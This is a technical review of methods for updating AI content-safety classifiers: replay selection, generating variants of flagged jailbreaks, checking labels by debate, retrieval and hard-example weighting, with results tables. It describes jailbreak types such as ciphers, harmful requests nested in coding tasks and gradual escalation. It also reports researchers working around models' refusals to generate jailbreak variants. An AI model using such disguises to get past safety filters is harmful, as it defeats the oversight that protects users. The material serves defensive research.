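One of their measures is PR-AUC, the area under the curve that plots precision against recall as the score threshold falls. *From Failure Taxonomy to Intervention* also uses it because violations are rare. Suppose 2 of 10 items are bad. If they score highest and third-highest, precision is 1 when the threshold reaches the first bad item and 2/3 when it reaches the second. The average, 0.83, approximates the area. If they rank ninth and tenth, the precisions are 1/9 and 2/10, and the average is 0.16.

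The table shows a stress test on the final month. The last two columns give the miss rate if the system passed the lowest-scoring 30% or 50% of items.

| Examples chosen for replay | PR-AUC | Miss rate, 30% passed | Miss rate, 50% passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model errors | 0.072 | 60.72% | 71.92% |
| Hybrid | 0.533 | 6.24% | 21.35% |
| Random | 0.585 | 7.57% | 15.56% |
| Uncertain scores | 0.589 | 6.99% | 16.00% |

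Training the model on its errors made it perform worse than random ordering. When half of all items were passed, the model missed 71.92% of the bad ones, while random ordering would have missed about 50%. The model therefore tended to give bad items lower scores than good ones.

Gao and colleagues think the model overfitted to distorted labels, since the recorded errors are mostly those that selective feedback allowed people to see. In the worked example, reviewers would know of 9,400 false alarms and only 9 misses, so a batch drawn from known errors would contain almost no harmful items.

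The collapse may also have a simpler cause. If a model is trained only on its errors, every high-scoring example is labelled harmless and every low-scoring one is labelled harmful, so the model could learn to reverse its own ranking even if people had labelled everything. Gao and colleagues don't run the same test with complete labels, so it's unclear how much of the collapse was due to selective feedback.

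Their preferred method starts with a representative sample and adds uncertain and recent examples. It accepts a batch $B$ only if

$$|\pi(B) - \pi_{\text{nat}}| \le \delta_\pi \quad \text{and} \quad \text{JS}(p(B)\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}}) \le \delta_{\text{JS}}$$

The first condition keeps the share of bad items in the batch, $\pi(B)$, close to the estimated share in traffic. The second compares the distribution of scores in the batch with a reference distribution, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two are identical. If a batch fails either condition, the system adds representative examples and shrinks the other groups in proportion.

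For example, suppose 5% of traffic is bad and the tolerance is one percentage point. A batch has 25,000 representative examples (5% bad), 15,000 uncertain ones (12% bad) and 10,000 recent ones (6% bad). Overall, 7.3% of the batch is bad, so the system rejects it. A batch with 40,000 representative, 6,000 uncertain and 4,000 recent examples would be 5.9% bad, which meets the first condition.

These limits depend on an accurate estimate of what traffic contains. In the earlier audit example, 5.6% of the labelled items were harmful, compared with an estimated 1.5% of all items. An operator who used the 5.6% figure would aim for almost four times as many harmful examples as they should.

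Averaged over the monthly cycles, and with inverse-propensity weighting, the constrained method did best:

| Method | PR-AUC | Miss rate, 30% passed | Miss rate, 50% passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 0.478 | 13.00% | 21.69% |
| Random replay | 0.531 | 8.59% | 17.73% |
| Constrained replay | 0.554 | 5.95% | 13.29% |

When half the items were passed, constrained replay missed a quarter fewer bad items than random replay. Random replay is a strong and simple baseline, having closed almost half the gap between no retraining and the best method. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the constraints from the effect of choosing uncertain and recent examples, so either could explain the extra gain. The hybrid's poor result in the stress test suggests that mixing sources isn't enough by itself, though that result comes from a single month.

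Gao and colleagues tested replay only offline, on past data. The production gains came from the original model, before any of this retraining. Gao and colleagues also don't report the number of audited items or confidence intervals for the miss rates, so it's hard to know how much of the difference in those rates is noise.

The biggest limit in applying PinSieve to content safety is that it judges one content-quality signal on images, with consistent expert labels. Harmful requests to an AI system are often rarer, and some of the people who write them are trying to get past the classifier. A representative sample of last month's traffic may contain few examples of a new way to disguise a harmful request, or none that anyone has labelled.

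## Turning a few flagged cases into a usable defence

When an operator confirms a new kind of failure, it may have only one example, or a few dozen. A classifier trained on so few tends to learn those examples and little else. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, measured this effect with jailbreaks. They fine-tuned a classifier on many copies of one successful jailbreak of each type, and about 12% of new attacks still got through. When they replaced the copies with generated variants, up to 1,000 per type, the figure fell to about 1.3%. Both training sets were the same size, so the improvement came from the variety of the examples.

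### Expanding a case step by step

Suppose a policy forbids fake customer reviews, and the classifier allows a request to write one for a restaurant. The first step is to describe what makes the request a violation, such as "asks for praise that will be posted under a false identity." "Asks for a restaurant review" would be a worse description because it leaves out fake hotel reviews and includes honest restaurant reviews. Peng and colleagues include this step by instructing the generating model to summarize the attack's strategy before it writes a variant.

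The next step is to generate variants of the flagged cases. If the classifier missed a new disguise, the variants should keep the disguise and change the harmful goal, as Peng and colleagues do. If it missed a new topic, they should keep the harm and change the wording. In *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training*, Ilin, Matevosyan and colleagues (2025) start from examples written by people. A language model lists related concepts, puts them in sentences that users might plausibly write, and then changes the style and tone.

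The operator then has to check the results. For the invented review policy, a batch might include these:

| Generated request | Intended label | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Praise for a hotel, in the voice of a guest, for the owner to post | Harmful | Keep |
| The same request with a different hotel name | Harmful | Drop as a near-duplicate |
| Help with a review of a hotel where the user stayed | Harmful | Drop or relabel, because it is harmless |
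| An email that invites real guests to leave a review | Harmless | Keep |
| Advice on how to spot fake reviews | Harmless | Keep |

Wrong labels are common. Peng and colleagues give an example of a variant that should have been a request for a weapon but is a request for help building a warning device for a community emergency plan, and they say many variants failed to follow the original. Their classifier improved anyway, so training can tolerate some wrong labels. But labelling a harmless request as harmful trains the classifier to block it, and their test of harmless requests was poorly suited to detecting that problem.

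To filter out bad labels, Ilin and colleagues train a model until its errors on the training data separate into distinct groups, then drop the group with the largest errors. F1 rose on all four of their test sets, including from 0.49 to 0.59 on ToxicChat, but PR-AUC fell slightly on two.

Asking the generator for harder examples makes label checks more important. Ilin and colleagues rewarded a generator for examples that the classifier got wrong, and the generator learned to produce mislabelled examples, which are hard for any good classifier. After two rounds, the classifier's F1 on ToxicChat was 0.47, down from 0.69 before it had trained on any of the generator's output. The reward doesn't explain the whole drop. Training on examples from an earlier, unrewarded version of the generator had already cut F1 to 0.57, but it also raised PR-AUC, which suggests a badly placed threshold. After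 the second rewarded round, PR-AUC was also below its starting value.

Near-duplicates are a smaller problem, but they give extra weight to details the generator repeats. One way to remove them is to group similar examples by their embeddings and keep the most central one in each group. *Class-RAG* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2024) does this to build a compact library of examples for a moderation system at Meta, with seven groups of harmless examples for each concept.

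The harmless half of the training set must also include the new form or topic, or the classifier may learn to block every instance of it. Peng and colleagues used ordinary chat for this half, while Ming and colleagues generated harmless examples with the same form or topic as the harmful ones.

Developers can also generate training data from a written rule when they have no flagged cases yet. *Constitutional Classifiers* describes generating the data from a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, so developers can respond to a new threat by changing the list and regenerating the data.

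### The Rapid Response experiment

Peng and colleagues built a benchmark from six types of attack, including ciphers, harmful requests nested in a coding task, and conversations that escalate gradually. They tested each defence on new attacks made in the same way and on altered ones, such as a different cipher. The harmful goals in the training and test sets didn't overlap. Each defence received between 1 and 25 successful attacks of each type, together with the variants that a language model generated from them. There were five defences:

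- Fine-tuning retrains Llama Guard 2, the classifier that screens requests.
- The embedding method fits a simple statistical classifier to embeddings of the prompts.
- Pattern matching blocks prompts that match text-search rules written by a language model.
- The few-shot method leaves Llama Guard 2 unchanged and shows it the five known attacks or variants most similar to each new prompt.
- The defence prompt adds a short text to the user's request to neutralize the attack.

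Fine-tuning worked best. After one observed example of each type of attack, it cut the success rate of similar attacks by 99.6% and of altered attacks by 93.6%, averaged over three language models. If 50 in 100 attacks had worked before, fewer than one in 100 similar attacks and about three in 100 altered ones would work afterwards. Pattern matching cut the success rate of similar attacks at least 15-fold after one example, but its effect weakened much more on altered ones than fine-tuning's did, as one would expect of rules tied to particular strings of text.

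Using a better generator also helped, though less predictably than generating more variants. Attacks on the fine-tuned classifier succeeded about 40% less often with the strongest generator than with the weakest, but some generators in between did worse than weaker ones.

It is harder to judge how many more harmless requests the defences would refuse. All five refused more prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and fine-tuning added the fewest refusals. But WildChat also supplied the harmless training prompts, and Peng and colleagues acknowledge that this probably explains part of the good result. They also reset the fine-tuned classifier's threshold to keep its refusal rate where it had been. The WildChat prompts had already passed two moderation filters, which would have removed many of the harmless requests that a classifier is most likely to block. An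 operator would learn more from testing harmless requests that look suspicious, such as an innocent message in cipher or a nurse's question about overdoses.

A later paper, *Rapid Poison*, repeats the method with a newer classifier, Llama Guard 4, and finds almost no false positives on exam questions in several formats when nobody tampers with the data. This is reassuring about ordinary use because the questions didn't come from the training source, but they are still far from the policy boundary.

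Companies have also adopted the idea. According to *Rapid Poison*, Anthropic uses this framework in the stricter ASL-3 safeguards it introduced in 2025. Anthropic itself mentions "a range of rapid response options with different tradeoffs". Sangfor's production system is closer to the original method, but it starts from more cases and uses three models for generation.

The experiment assumes that the operator can recognize a successful attack afterwards by checking the answer. If nobody notices an error, there is no example to expand. Peng and colleagues add that rapid response suits harms that build up over many exchanges. If a single answer can do serious damage, a fix the next day is too late to prevent it.

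### Checking labels by debate

The most useful examples are near the policy boundary, where labels are hardest to check. *BARRED* (Mazza and Levi, 2026) uses a debate between models to check these labels. Mazza and Levi both work at the AI company Plurai, so they have an interest in the result.

The system needs a written policy and a few unlabelled examples. A model first lists ways cases can differ. For a rule about users who repeat the same message three times, one difference is whether a small change of wording reverses the meaning. The system picks a difference and a label at random, and the model writes a borderline example that fits both, along with a reason for the label.

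An "advocate" model then defends the intended label and never changes its position. Two "judge" models each choose a label, read the arguments, and choose again. If $\chi_i^{(t)}$ is 1 when judge $i$ agrees with the intended label after round $t$, and 0 otherwise, the system accepts the example when

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} \chi_i^{(t)} = k \quad \text{for some } t \le T$$

The system uses $k = 2$ judges and at most $T = 2$ rounds, and both judges must agree with the label in the same round. If they don't, the generator rewrites the example to address their objections, and the system discards it after too many failed attempts.

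In one debate, the example explained how an ingredient in flu vaccines works, and its intended label was "no health advice". One judge at first called it health advice but changed its verdict after reading that the text recommended nothing, and the system kept the example.

Mazza and Levi trained small classifiers on 1,000 examples per task and compared ways of checking the labels. Accuracy on human-labelled test data was 0.85 with debate, 0.58 with no check, and 0.53 when a single model criticized and revised its own examples. The test sets were roughly balanced between the two labels, so 0.53 is close to guessing. Self-review may do badly because the model tends to justify its first judgement.

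These results are strong evidence for checking labels but weaker evidence for using debate to do it. The comparison doesn't include a version in which two judges vote without debating, and the version without checks also skips the rewriting of bad examples. In 1,350 debates on one task, a little over 30% involved disagreement, a change of mind, or a shared objection to the label. In the rest, the judges agreed with the label from the start, so a vote would have accepted those examples too. The advocate also defends wrong labels as firmly as right ones, so it may sometimes persuade a judge who was correct. Because GPT-5-mini played every role, a misreading of the policy shared by all its copies would go unnoticed.

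### Leaving the classifier's weights alone

A classifier can also use new cases without being retrained. *Class-RAG* describes a classifier that looks up labelled examples each time it makes a decision. It turns a request into an embedding, finds the two nearest harmless and two nearest harmful examples in its library, and gives them to a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. The operator can change the classifier's behaviour by adding examples to the library. Chen and colleagues say that this takes effect within minutes to hours, compared with days to weeks for retraining.

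Chen and colleagues' main test used prompts for image generators from a dataset on which the classifier did badly. Averaged over plain prompts and eight kinds of altered spelling and spacing, PR-AUC was 0.235. Adding 1,691 examples to the library raised it to 0.677, and the first 212 would have been enough for about 60% of that gain. However, the new examples came from the same sources as the test prompts, and the harmless ones in this dataset were photo captions, so the classifier may partly have learned to recognize captions. They also didn't retrain a classifier on the same 1,691 examples, so the test shows that retrieval is quick to update, but not whether it is as accurate as retraining.

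Peng and colleagues did make that comparison in their own setting, because their few-shot defence is a simple form of retrieval. It used the same classifier and variants as fine-tuning but stopped fewer attacks, both similar and altered. Some of that gap may be because their classifier, unlike Class-RAG's, had not been trained to use retrieved examples.

Retrieval may also be better at adding blocks than at removing them. Chen and colleagues swapped every label in the library to test whether the classifier's verdicts would change. It changed its verdict on 99.5% of the harmless prompts it had passed, but on only 12.3% of the harmful prompts it had blocked. They attribute this to the safety training of the underlying model. This resistance to change is useful if somebody tampers with the library, but an operator who adds harmless examples to stop over-blocking may find that many of them have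 little effect.

Some classifiers, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, take a written policy as input, so a new rule applies as soon as someone writes it. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI* reports that OpenAI uses an internal counterpart, Safety Reasoner, to update policies in production faster than it could retrain a classifier. New models often start under stricter policies, which OpenAI adjusts as it learns how people use the models. In March 2026, OpenAI also published ready-made policies for protecting teenagers.

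OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports that the larger model was 46.3% accurate when applying several policies at once. An answer counts as correct only if it is right under every policy, so this score is lower than the model's accuracy on individual policies. With five policies and independent errors, for example, 86% accuracy on each would give about the same score. On the same test, GPT-5 with reasoning scored 43.2% and Safety Reasoner scored 52.2%.

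Mazza and Levi's experiments include a direct comparison between small trained classifiers and models that read the policy. These are accuracies on the human-labelled tests:

| Classifier | Repeated messages | Employees' locations | Research plans | Health advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B, trained on 1,000 synthetic examples | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, trained on 1,000 synthetic examples | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.79 |
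| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, reading the policy | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| GPT-5-mini, reading the policy | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.73 |

Before training, the 14B model scored between 0.48 and 0.60. After training, it roughly matched GPT-5-mini, which had generated its training data, on three tasks and beat it on health advice. Each test has between 112 and 200 items, so a gap of 0.02 is two to four items. The 3B model's lead over gpt-oss-safeguard is small enough to be noise on any one task. None of the tasks involves people trying to disguise a harmful request, so the table is better evidence of how well the models apply new rules than of how well they catch new disguises.

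The three methods compare roughly as follows:

| | Retraining on expanded cases | Retrieving examples | Reading a policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to make a change | Days to weeks, or about a day in Sangfor's automated system | Minutes to hours | As long as it takes to write the rule |
| Cost of each decision | Lowest | A search and a longer input | Highest, because the model reasons first |
| Best suited to | A disguise with many variants | Requests close to known cases | A new rule that is easy to state |
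| Main weakness | May get worse at older cases | Weak against unfamiliar variants | Can be less accurate than a well-trained classifier |

The compute and time each decision takes matter because a classifier screens every request. To limit them, OpenAI uses smaller, faster classifiers to select what Safety Reasoner examines, and sometimes runs Safety Reasoner in the background while the user gets an answer. Safety Reasoner doesn't examine harmful requests that the smaller classifiers miss, so those classifiers still need retraining on such requests.

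Ming and colleagues object that an attack in a new form matches none of the existing rules, and that stored examples generalize poorly to variants of an attack. Both objections seem right for disguised attacks. For a newly restricted topic in plain wording, adding a sentence to the policy may be enough. It would make sense to use a policy change or a few stored examples as a stopgap to block the most obvious repeats while expanding the set of flagged cases and retraining the classifier.

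### What expansion cannot add

Generating 4,000 examples from 30 cases doesn't provide the information of 4,000 cases. If some variation accounts for a share $p$ of a new kind of attack, the chance that it is missing from $n$ independently collected cases is

$$(1-p)^n$$

If a variation accounts for 5% of attacks, there is about a 21% chance that 30 independent flagged cases include no example of it. For a variation that accounts for 2%, the chance is about 55%. Cases from a single customer are less varied than independent ones, so the real chance of missing a variation is higher. Expanding the set with generated examples helps only if the generator produces the missing variation without being shown an example.

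A generator trained on text about many kinds of fraud can sometimes turn a fake restaurant review into a fake medical testimonial that no customer has reported. Mazza and Levi found that accuracy rose quickly at first, then more slowly, as their system listed more ways for cases to differ. The list was limited to differences that the model writing it could produce.

Safety training limits what a generator will produce. *Rapid Poison* reports that GPT and Claude models refused to write jailbreak variants, so the experimenters used Gemini. Ming and colleagues combine several models partly to get around such refusals. A model that complies may still tone down the harm, as with the warning device, leaving the operator with many mild examples and few serious ones. Generators also lack the skill to write some forms, so anyone expanding a case in an obscure cipher has to check that the variants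 decode to readable text.

Variation missing from the training data is hard to notice because test data made the same way lacks it too. The classifiers that Mazza and Levi trained with debate scored 0.99 on synthetic test data and 0.85 on human-labelled data. An operator who saw only the synthetic score would think the problem was solved. People had verified the synthetic labels, so careless labelling probably doesn't explain the gap.

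Ilin and colleagues ran into a similar limit with whole categories of harm. Their classifier, trained on generated examples, had an F1 of 0.62 on OpenAI's moderation test set, compared with 0.81 for the best earlier system. They suspect the test set contains kinds of harm that their training data barely covered.

How much this matters depends on how fast the attacks change. Piet and colleagues saw jailbreaks change gradually, which favours expansion because next month's attacks will often be close to variants the generator can already write. But a new technique unlike any of the seed cases has to be found in live use first, and generating more variants of the old ones won't help find it.

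## Choosing hard examples and deciding how many easy ones to keep

The deployed classifier already labels many of the examples in an expanded batch correctly. Training on all of these easy examples takes computing time and improves the classifier little, but leaving them all out can make it worse. An operator therefore needs a way to tell which examples are hard and a rule for how many easy ones to keep. The operator also has to decide separately what order to present the examples in.

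### Measures of difficulty

Loss is the simplest measure of how hard an example is. If a classifier gives probability $p$ to an example's label in the training data, its loss on that example is $-\log p$, which is 0.11 when $p$ is 0.9 and 2.3 when $p$ is 0.1. Training adjusts the model to lower the total loss, so examples with a high loss tend to affect the model most.

Another measure of difficulty is the error rate over repeated samples. Many guard models write their verdict as text, and sampling with some randomness can produce different verdicts for the same request. A classifier that answers wrongly on three of eight attempts has an error rate of 37.5% on that example.

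Confidence can mean two things. Sangfor's system uses the probability that the classifier gives to its own verdict. Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Cartography*, use the probability it gives to the label, averaged over $E$ passes through the training data:

$$\hat\mu_i = \frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E} p_e(y_i \mid x_i)$$

If an example is labeled "harmful" and the classifier gives that label a probability of 5%, the classifier's confidence is 95% by the first definition and 5% by the second.

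Swayamdipta and colleagues also measure variability, the standard deviation of those probabilities across passes. They call examples with high variability ambiguous, such as one with probabilities of 0.2, 0.9, 0.4, 0.8 and 0.3, which has a mean of 0.52 and a variability of 0.28. An example is hard to learn, in their terms, if its probability stays low with almost no variability, for instance near 0.05 on every pass.

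The last measure is disagreement between models, which can also reveal errors in live traffic.

### Why a mislabelled example looks hard

A wrong label can make an example look extremely hard by confidence, loss and repeated attempts, even when the classifier is right. Suppose a tired reviewer marks a request for help with an honest hotel review as harmful, and a good classifier gives that label a probability of 0.02. The loss is then 3.9, about 37 times the loss when the label has a probability of 0.9. If the classifier is run repeatedly, its prediction differs from the label nearly every time.

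A mislabeled example looks hard if the operator counts how many models contradict the label, since nearly all of them do, but it looks easy if the operator only compares the models with each other, since they agree. When several models agree with each other and contradict the label, it makes sense to check the label before training on it.

Swayamdipta and colleagues found that many of the hard-to-learn examples in their datasets were labelling errors. *Smart Cuts* (2025), a paper on finding vulnerabilities in code, lists noise, bad labels and real complexity as reasons a model keeps getting an example wrong. But discarding all such examples would be a mistake. *Learning from others' mistakes* (2020) found that the examples a weak model gets confidently wrong mostly fall in the same hard-to-learn region. Its method gives these examples more weight when training a stronger model, so that the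 model relies less on biases in the dataset.

There is some evidence of this problem in content safety too. In *GuardReasoner*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained a family of reasoning classifiers. Three annotators re-examined apparent errors that the largest version made on public test sets. Its average F1 rose from 84.09 to 90.98 with the corrected labels, so many of the apparent errors may have been bad labels. However, the annotators could see the model's verdict and reasoning, which may have swayed them. They also checked only its apparent errors, so the corrections could hardly lower its score. On harmful requests, the same corrections raised Llama Guard 3's F1 by only 0.9 points.

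### Mining and weighting hard examples

Hard-example mining trains the model on the examples with the highest loss and discards the rest. Loss weighting keeps every example but changes how much each one counts. The best-known version is the focal loss, which Lin, Goyal and colleagues (2017), in *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection*, developed for finding objects in images:

$$\text{FL}(p) = -(1-p)^{\gamma}\log p$$

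The factor $(1-p)^{\gamma}$ is the weight. With $\gamma = 0$ this is the ordinary loss, and a larger $\gamma$ reduces the influence of easy examples further. At $\gamma = 2$, the setting that worked best for Lin and colleagues, the values are:

| Probability of the label, $p$ | Ordinary loss | Weight | Focal loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.105 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.25 | 0.173 |
| 0.1 | 2.303 | 0.81 | 1.865 |
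| 0.02 | 3.912 | 0.96 | 3.757 |

In a training set with 1,000 easy examples at $p = 0.9$ and 10 hard ones at $p = 0.1$, the easy examples account for 82% of the total ordinary loss but only 5% of the total focal loss. If the set also contains five mislabelled examples at $p = 0.02$, they account for 13% of the ordinary loss and 49% of the focal loss, despite being only about 0.5% of the set.

The focal loss suits data with very few positive examples and reliable labels. An object detector may examine about 100,000 places in an image, only a few of which contain an object. On this task, the focal loss gave an average precision of 36.0 out of 100, compared with 32.8 for the best version of hard-example mining. This suggests that giving easy examples a small weight is better than discarding them. Too much emphasis on hard examples also lowered the score. With a smaller network, average precision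 rose from 31.1 at $\gamma = 0$ to 34.0 at $\gamma = 2$, then fell to 32.2 at $\gamma = 5$.

Methods for data with unreliable labels give high-loss examples less weight instead of more. *Meta-Weight-Net* (2019) describes both approaches, and *Learning to Reweight Examples for Robust Deep Learning* (2018) warns that hard examples are not always preferable when the data contains outliers and noise. *Exponentiated Gradient Reweighting for Robust Training Under Label Noise and Beyond* (2021) points out that mislabelled examples have larger losses than clean ones, so a model may overfit to them even when all examples have equal weight. But an operator can't simply choose the weights that minimize the loss, because all the weight would go to the single easiest example.

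*LiLAW* (2025) learns the weights during training to avoid fixing them in advance. In its worked illustration, the starting settings greatly increase the loss on low-confidence examples but barely change it on a confidently wrong one, from 5.46 to 5.52. This gives borderline cases more weight without discarding confident errors.

Weighting by difficulty therefore makes most sense after somebody has checked the labels, which is hard to do for thousands of generated examples.

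Easy examples can also be necessary for training to work at all. Swayamdipta and colleagues trained a language model on thirds of WinoGrande, a set of sentences in which the model picks the right one of two options to fill a blank. They tested it on similar sentences and on an independent test set:

| Training examples | Accuracy, similar sentences | Accuracy, independent test |
|---|---|---|
| All | 79.7% | 86.0% |
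| Random third | 73.3% | 85.6% |
| Third with the highest confidence | 69.4% | 83.9% |
| Most ambiguous third | 78.7% | 87.6% |

Training on the most ambiguous third of the data gave almost the same accuracy as training on the full set when tested on similar sentences, and slightly better accuracy on the independent test. With less than a quarter of the data, however, training on the most ambiguous examples failed, and the model did no better than always giving the most common answer. At 17% of the data, replacing a few ambiguous examples with easy ones fixed this. Adding easy examples improved accuracy on similar sentences but lowered it on the independent test.

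### Preference training on hard examples

GuardReasoner is one of the few content safety classifiers with a published test of training on hard examples. Liu and colleagues first fine-tuned models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on about 127,000 examples with written reasoning. They then had each model produce several outputs for every training example and called an example hard if some outputs were right and others wrong.

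They also looked for hard examples with three other models, each trained on a different part of the data. This method found more hard examples, possibly because a model can memorize the labels of its training examples, including incorrect labels, which makes those examples look easy.

For each hard example, they paired a correct output with an incorrect one and trained the model to prefer the correct one. This is called direct preference optimization. Each pair has the weight

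$$\alpha = 1 + \text{Norm}(k_{\text{wrong}} - k_{\text{right}}, \gamma)$$

where $k_{\text{wrong}}$ and $k_{\text{right}}$ count the wrong and right outputs, and Norm scales the difference to lie between $-\gamma$ and $\gamma$. They set $\gamma$ to 0.2, so the weights range from 0.8 to 1.2 and the hardest pair counts at most 1.5 times as much as the easiest. The focal loss is much more aggressive, with a weight 81 times larger at $p = 0.1$ than at $p = 0.9$.

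The ablation, a test that adds or removes one part of a method at a time, gives these average F1 scores for detecting harmful requests, harmful answers and refusals:

| Model size | Before preference training | With its own hard examples | With hard examples from several models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 81.01 | 81.53 | 81.98 |
| 3B | 81.94 | 82.15 | 82.61 |
| 8B | 83.34 | 83.59 | 84.04 |

The average gains are consistent but all below one point, and some individual scores fell. In the smallest model, F1 on refusals rose from 85.99 to 88.97, but F1 on harmful requests fell from 78.57 to 77.18. An operator using that model only to screen requests would have done better without the extra training.

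The ablation isolates the effect of preference training, but not the effect of emphasizing hard examples. If the model always gets an example right, there is no wrong output to put in a preference pair, so a version with only easy examples may be impossible. A version that weighted all examples equally would have been possible and would have shown whether the weighting helps.

Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025), in *Safety Through Reasoning*, also found a small gain. Their classifier judged each training example four times and was right all four times on 85% of the examples. They treated examples it judged correctly two or three times as difficult, partly to separate real difficulty from bad labels. They added extra copies of the difficult examples to the full training set and trained the classifier again. This improved its results by about 0.5%, though some of the gain may come from the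 extra round of training. Reinforcement learning on the difficult examples lowered average F1 by 1.1% even in their best run.

They also found that training on a random 5,000 examples gave about the same average F1 as training on the full set. If most of the data is redundant, it is unsurprising that choosing examples carefully gave only a small gain.

### Sangfor's selection rule

Ming and colleagues use difficulty to decide which generated examples to train on. SESG first checks the labels, then runs the deployed classifier eight times on each example at a temperature of 1, which means it picks verdicts at random according to their probabilities. The system counts the wrong verdicts, $e$, and averages the classifier's confidence in its own verdicts, $\bar p$. An example is hard if

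$$e \ge 1 \quad \text{or} \quad \bar p \le 0.8$$

and easy otherwise. The confidence test is there for examples that the classifier gets right partly by luck.

This is a broad definition of hard. The verdict is the first token the classifier writes, so its probabilities should be the same on all eight passes. If the classifier gives the correct label a probability of $q$, an example with $q$ at or below 0.8 always counts as hard. Above 0.8, it counts as hard if at least one of the eight verdicts is wrong, which has probability $1 - q^8$. This probability is 57% at $q = 0.9$, 34% at $q = 0.95$ and 8% at $q = 0.99$. Many examples that the classifier usually gets right therefore stay in the training set. Since $q$ should be the same on every pass, reading it once would give almost the same information as eight passes.

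The three systems treat the examples most likely to be mislabelled quite differently:

| System | Always right | Sometimes right | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GuardReasoner | No preference pair | Used in preference pairs | No preference pair |
| Sreedhar and colleagues | No extra copy | Extra copy if two or three of four verdicts are right | No extra copy |
| SESG | Keeps some, or all if confidence is low | Keeps all | Keeps all |

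Keeping the examples that the classifier always gets wrong makes sense for SESG, which retrains on threats that the deployed classifier fails to recognize. Many of these examples are what the classifier needs to learn. But any mislabeled example that gets past the earlier check will almost certainly count as hard and stay in the training set.

After keeping every hard example, the system adds some easy ones. For each label $y$, harmful or harmless, let $H_y$ be the number of hard examples and $E_y$ the number of easy ones. The system keeps a random selection of

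$$\min(\rho_y H_y,\; E_y)$$

easy examples. The rate $\rho_y$ is 0.5 for the label that the classifier handles better and 0.25 for the other. On gambling, Sangfor's classifier mostly erred by letting harmful requests through, so it handled the harmless label better. On role-play framing it blocked nearly everything, so it handled the harmful label better.

Three invented examples from a gambling batch show how the rule works. The classifier labels a guide to a betting system harmless on six of eight passes, so the guide is hard and stays in. It correctly labels an article on betting fraud harmless on every pass, but with a confidence of only 0.72, so the article stays in too. It also correctly labels an anti-gambling leaflet harmless on every pass, with a confidence of 0.97, so the leaflet is easy and the system may drop it.

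Over the whole gambling batch of about 4,000 examples, the rule gives these counts:

| Label | Hard examples, all kept | Rate for easy examples | Easy examples kept | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 1,520 | 0.25 | 380 | 1,900 |
| Harmless | 560 | 0.5 | 280 | 840 |
| Total | 2,080 | | 660 | 2,740 |

Ming and colleagues don't give the counts for each label, but readers can calculate them from the training set sizes in their ablation. The system keeps easy harmless examples at a higher rate than easy harmful ones, but still adds fewer of them because there are fewer to choose from. This rule reduces the imbalance only a little, since the final set is 69% harmful, compared with 73% if the system had kept only the hard examples. Across six scenarios, the system kept between 50% and 70% of each batch.

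### Testing the rule on two scenarios

Ming and colleagues compared four ways of choosing examples for gambling and for role-play framing. "Reversed rates" means keeping more easy examples of the label the classifier handles worse. The sizes count only examples from the new batch, and the other columns are percentages.

| Scenario | Examples kept | Size | Recall | False positive rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
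| Gambling | Hard only | 2,080 | 89.92 | 8.77 | 90.06 |
| Gambling | Full batch | 4,000 | 96.92 | 2.01 | 97.32 |
| Gambling | Reversed rates | 2,980 | 96.64 | 8.02 | 94.00 |
| Gambling | Chosen rates | 2,740 | 98.88 | 1.50 | 98.61 |
| Role-play | Hard only | 1,674 | 89.37 | 3.11 | 89.37 |
| Role-play | Full batch | 4,000 | 97.62 | 1.40 | 98.46 |
| Role-play | Reversed rates | 2,368 | 95.32 | 1.40 | 97.26 |
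| Role-play | Chosen rates | 2,235 | 97.70 | 1.71 | 98.44 |

Training on hard examples alone gave the lowest F1 in both scenarios. On gambling, it gave the lowest recall and the highest false positive rate, so moving the threshold probably wouldn't have made up the difference. Training only on hard examples did far less damage here than at Pinterest, where replaying only the model's errors made its ranking worse than random.

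The role-play F1 for hard examples alone may be a misprint, because it is identical to the recall, 89.37. Given the share of harmful examples implied by the other rows, a recall of 89.37% and a false positive rate of 3.11% would give an F1 of about 93.6. With that F1, hard examples alone would still come last, but by less than four points instead of almost eight.

Easy examples clearly matter in these results, but part of the benefit may come from having more data, since the hard-only sets are the smallest. Ming and colleagues don't test a random selection of 2,740 or 2,235 examples, which might have done just as well, so it's hard to tell how much the measure of difficulty contributes.

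They conclude that the direction of the rates matters, because reversing them lowered F1 by 4.6 points on gambling and 1.2 on role-play. The gambling result is a little odd, because the false positive rate barely fell with the first 140 extra harmless examples, then fell sharply with the next 140. It was 8.77% for the hard-only set (560 harmless examples, going by the implied counts), 8.02% for the reversed set (700) and 1.50% for the chosen set (840). The amount of harmful data also differs between these sets, but a drop that sharp could be partly chance, and there are no repeat runs to rule that out.

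The chosen rates were 1.3 points better than the full batch on gambling and about the same on role-play. Their main advantage is that they need 32% fewer new examples for gambling and 44% fewer for role-play. This saving recurs because each update trains a fresh model on all the examples kept so far. However, it is modest compared with the roughly 200,000 records used to train Sangfor's original classifier. If every update also includes those records, keeping about 2,500 examples instead of 4,000 from each of 15 new scenarios would make the whole training set about 9% smaller.

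Only two scenarios were tested, so the exact rates of 0.5 and 0.25 are only a reasonable starting point. An operator who can check the labels of the whole batch and train on all of it would probably lose little by doing so.

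## Ordering training from easy to hard

Most developers shuffle their training examples. A curriculum instead presents them in a chosen order, usually from easy to hard. The order can change while the examples stay the same, as when two runs train on the same 2,740 examples, one shuffled and one sorted by difficulty. Sangfor's comparison of hard and easy examples varied which ones the system kept, so it doesn't show whether order matters.

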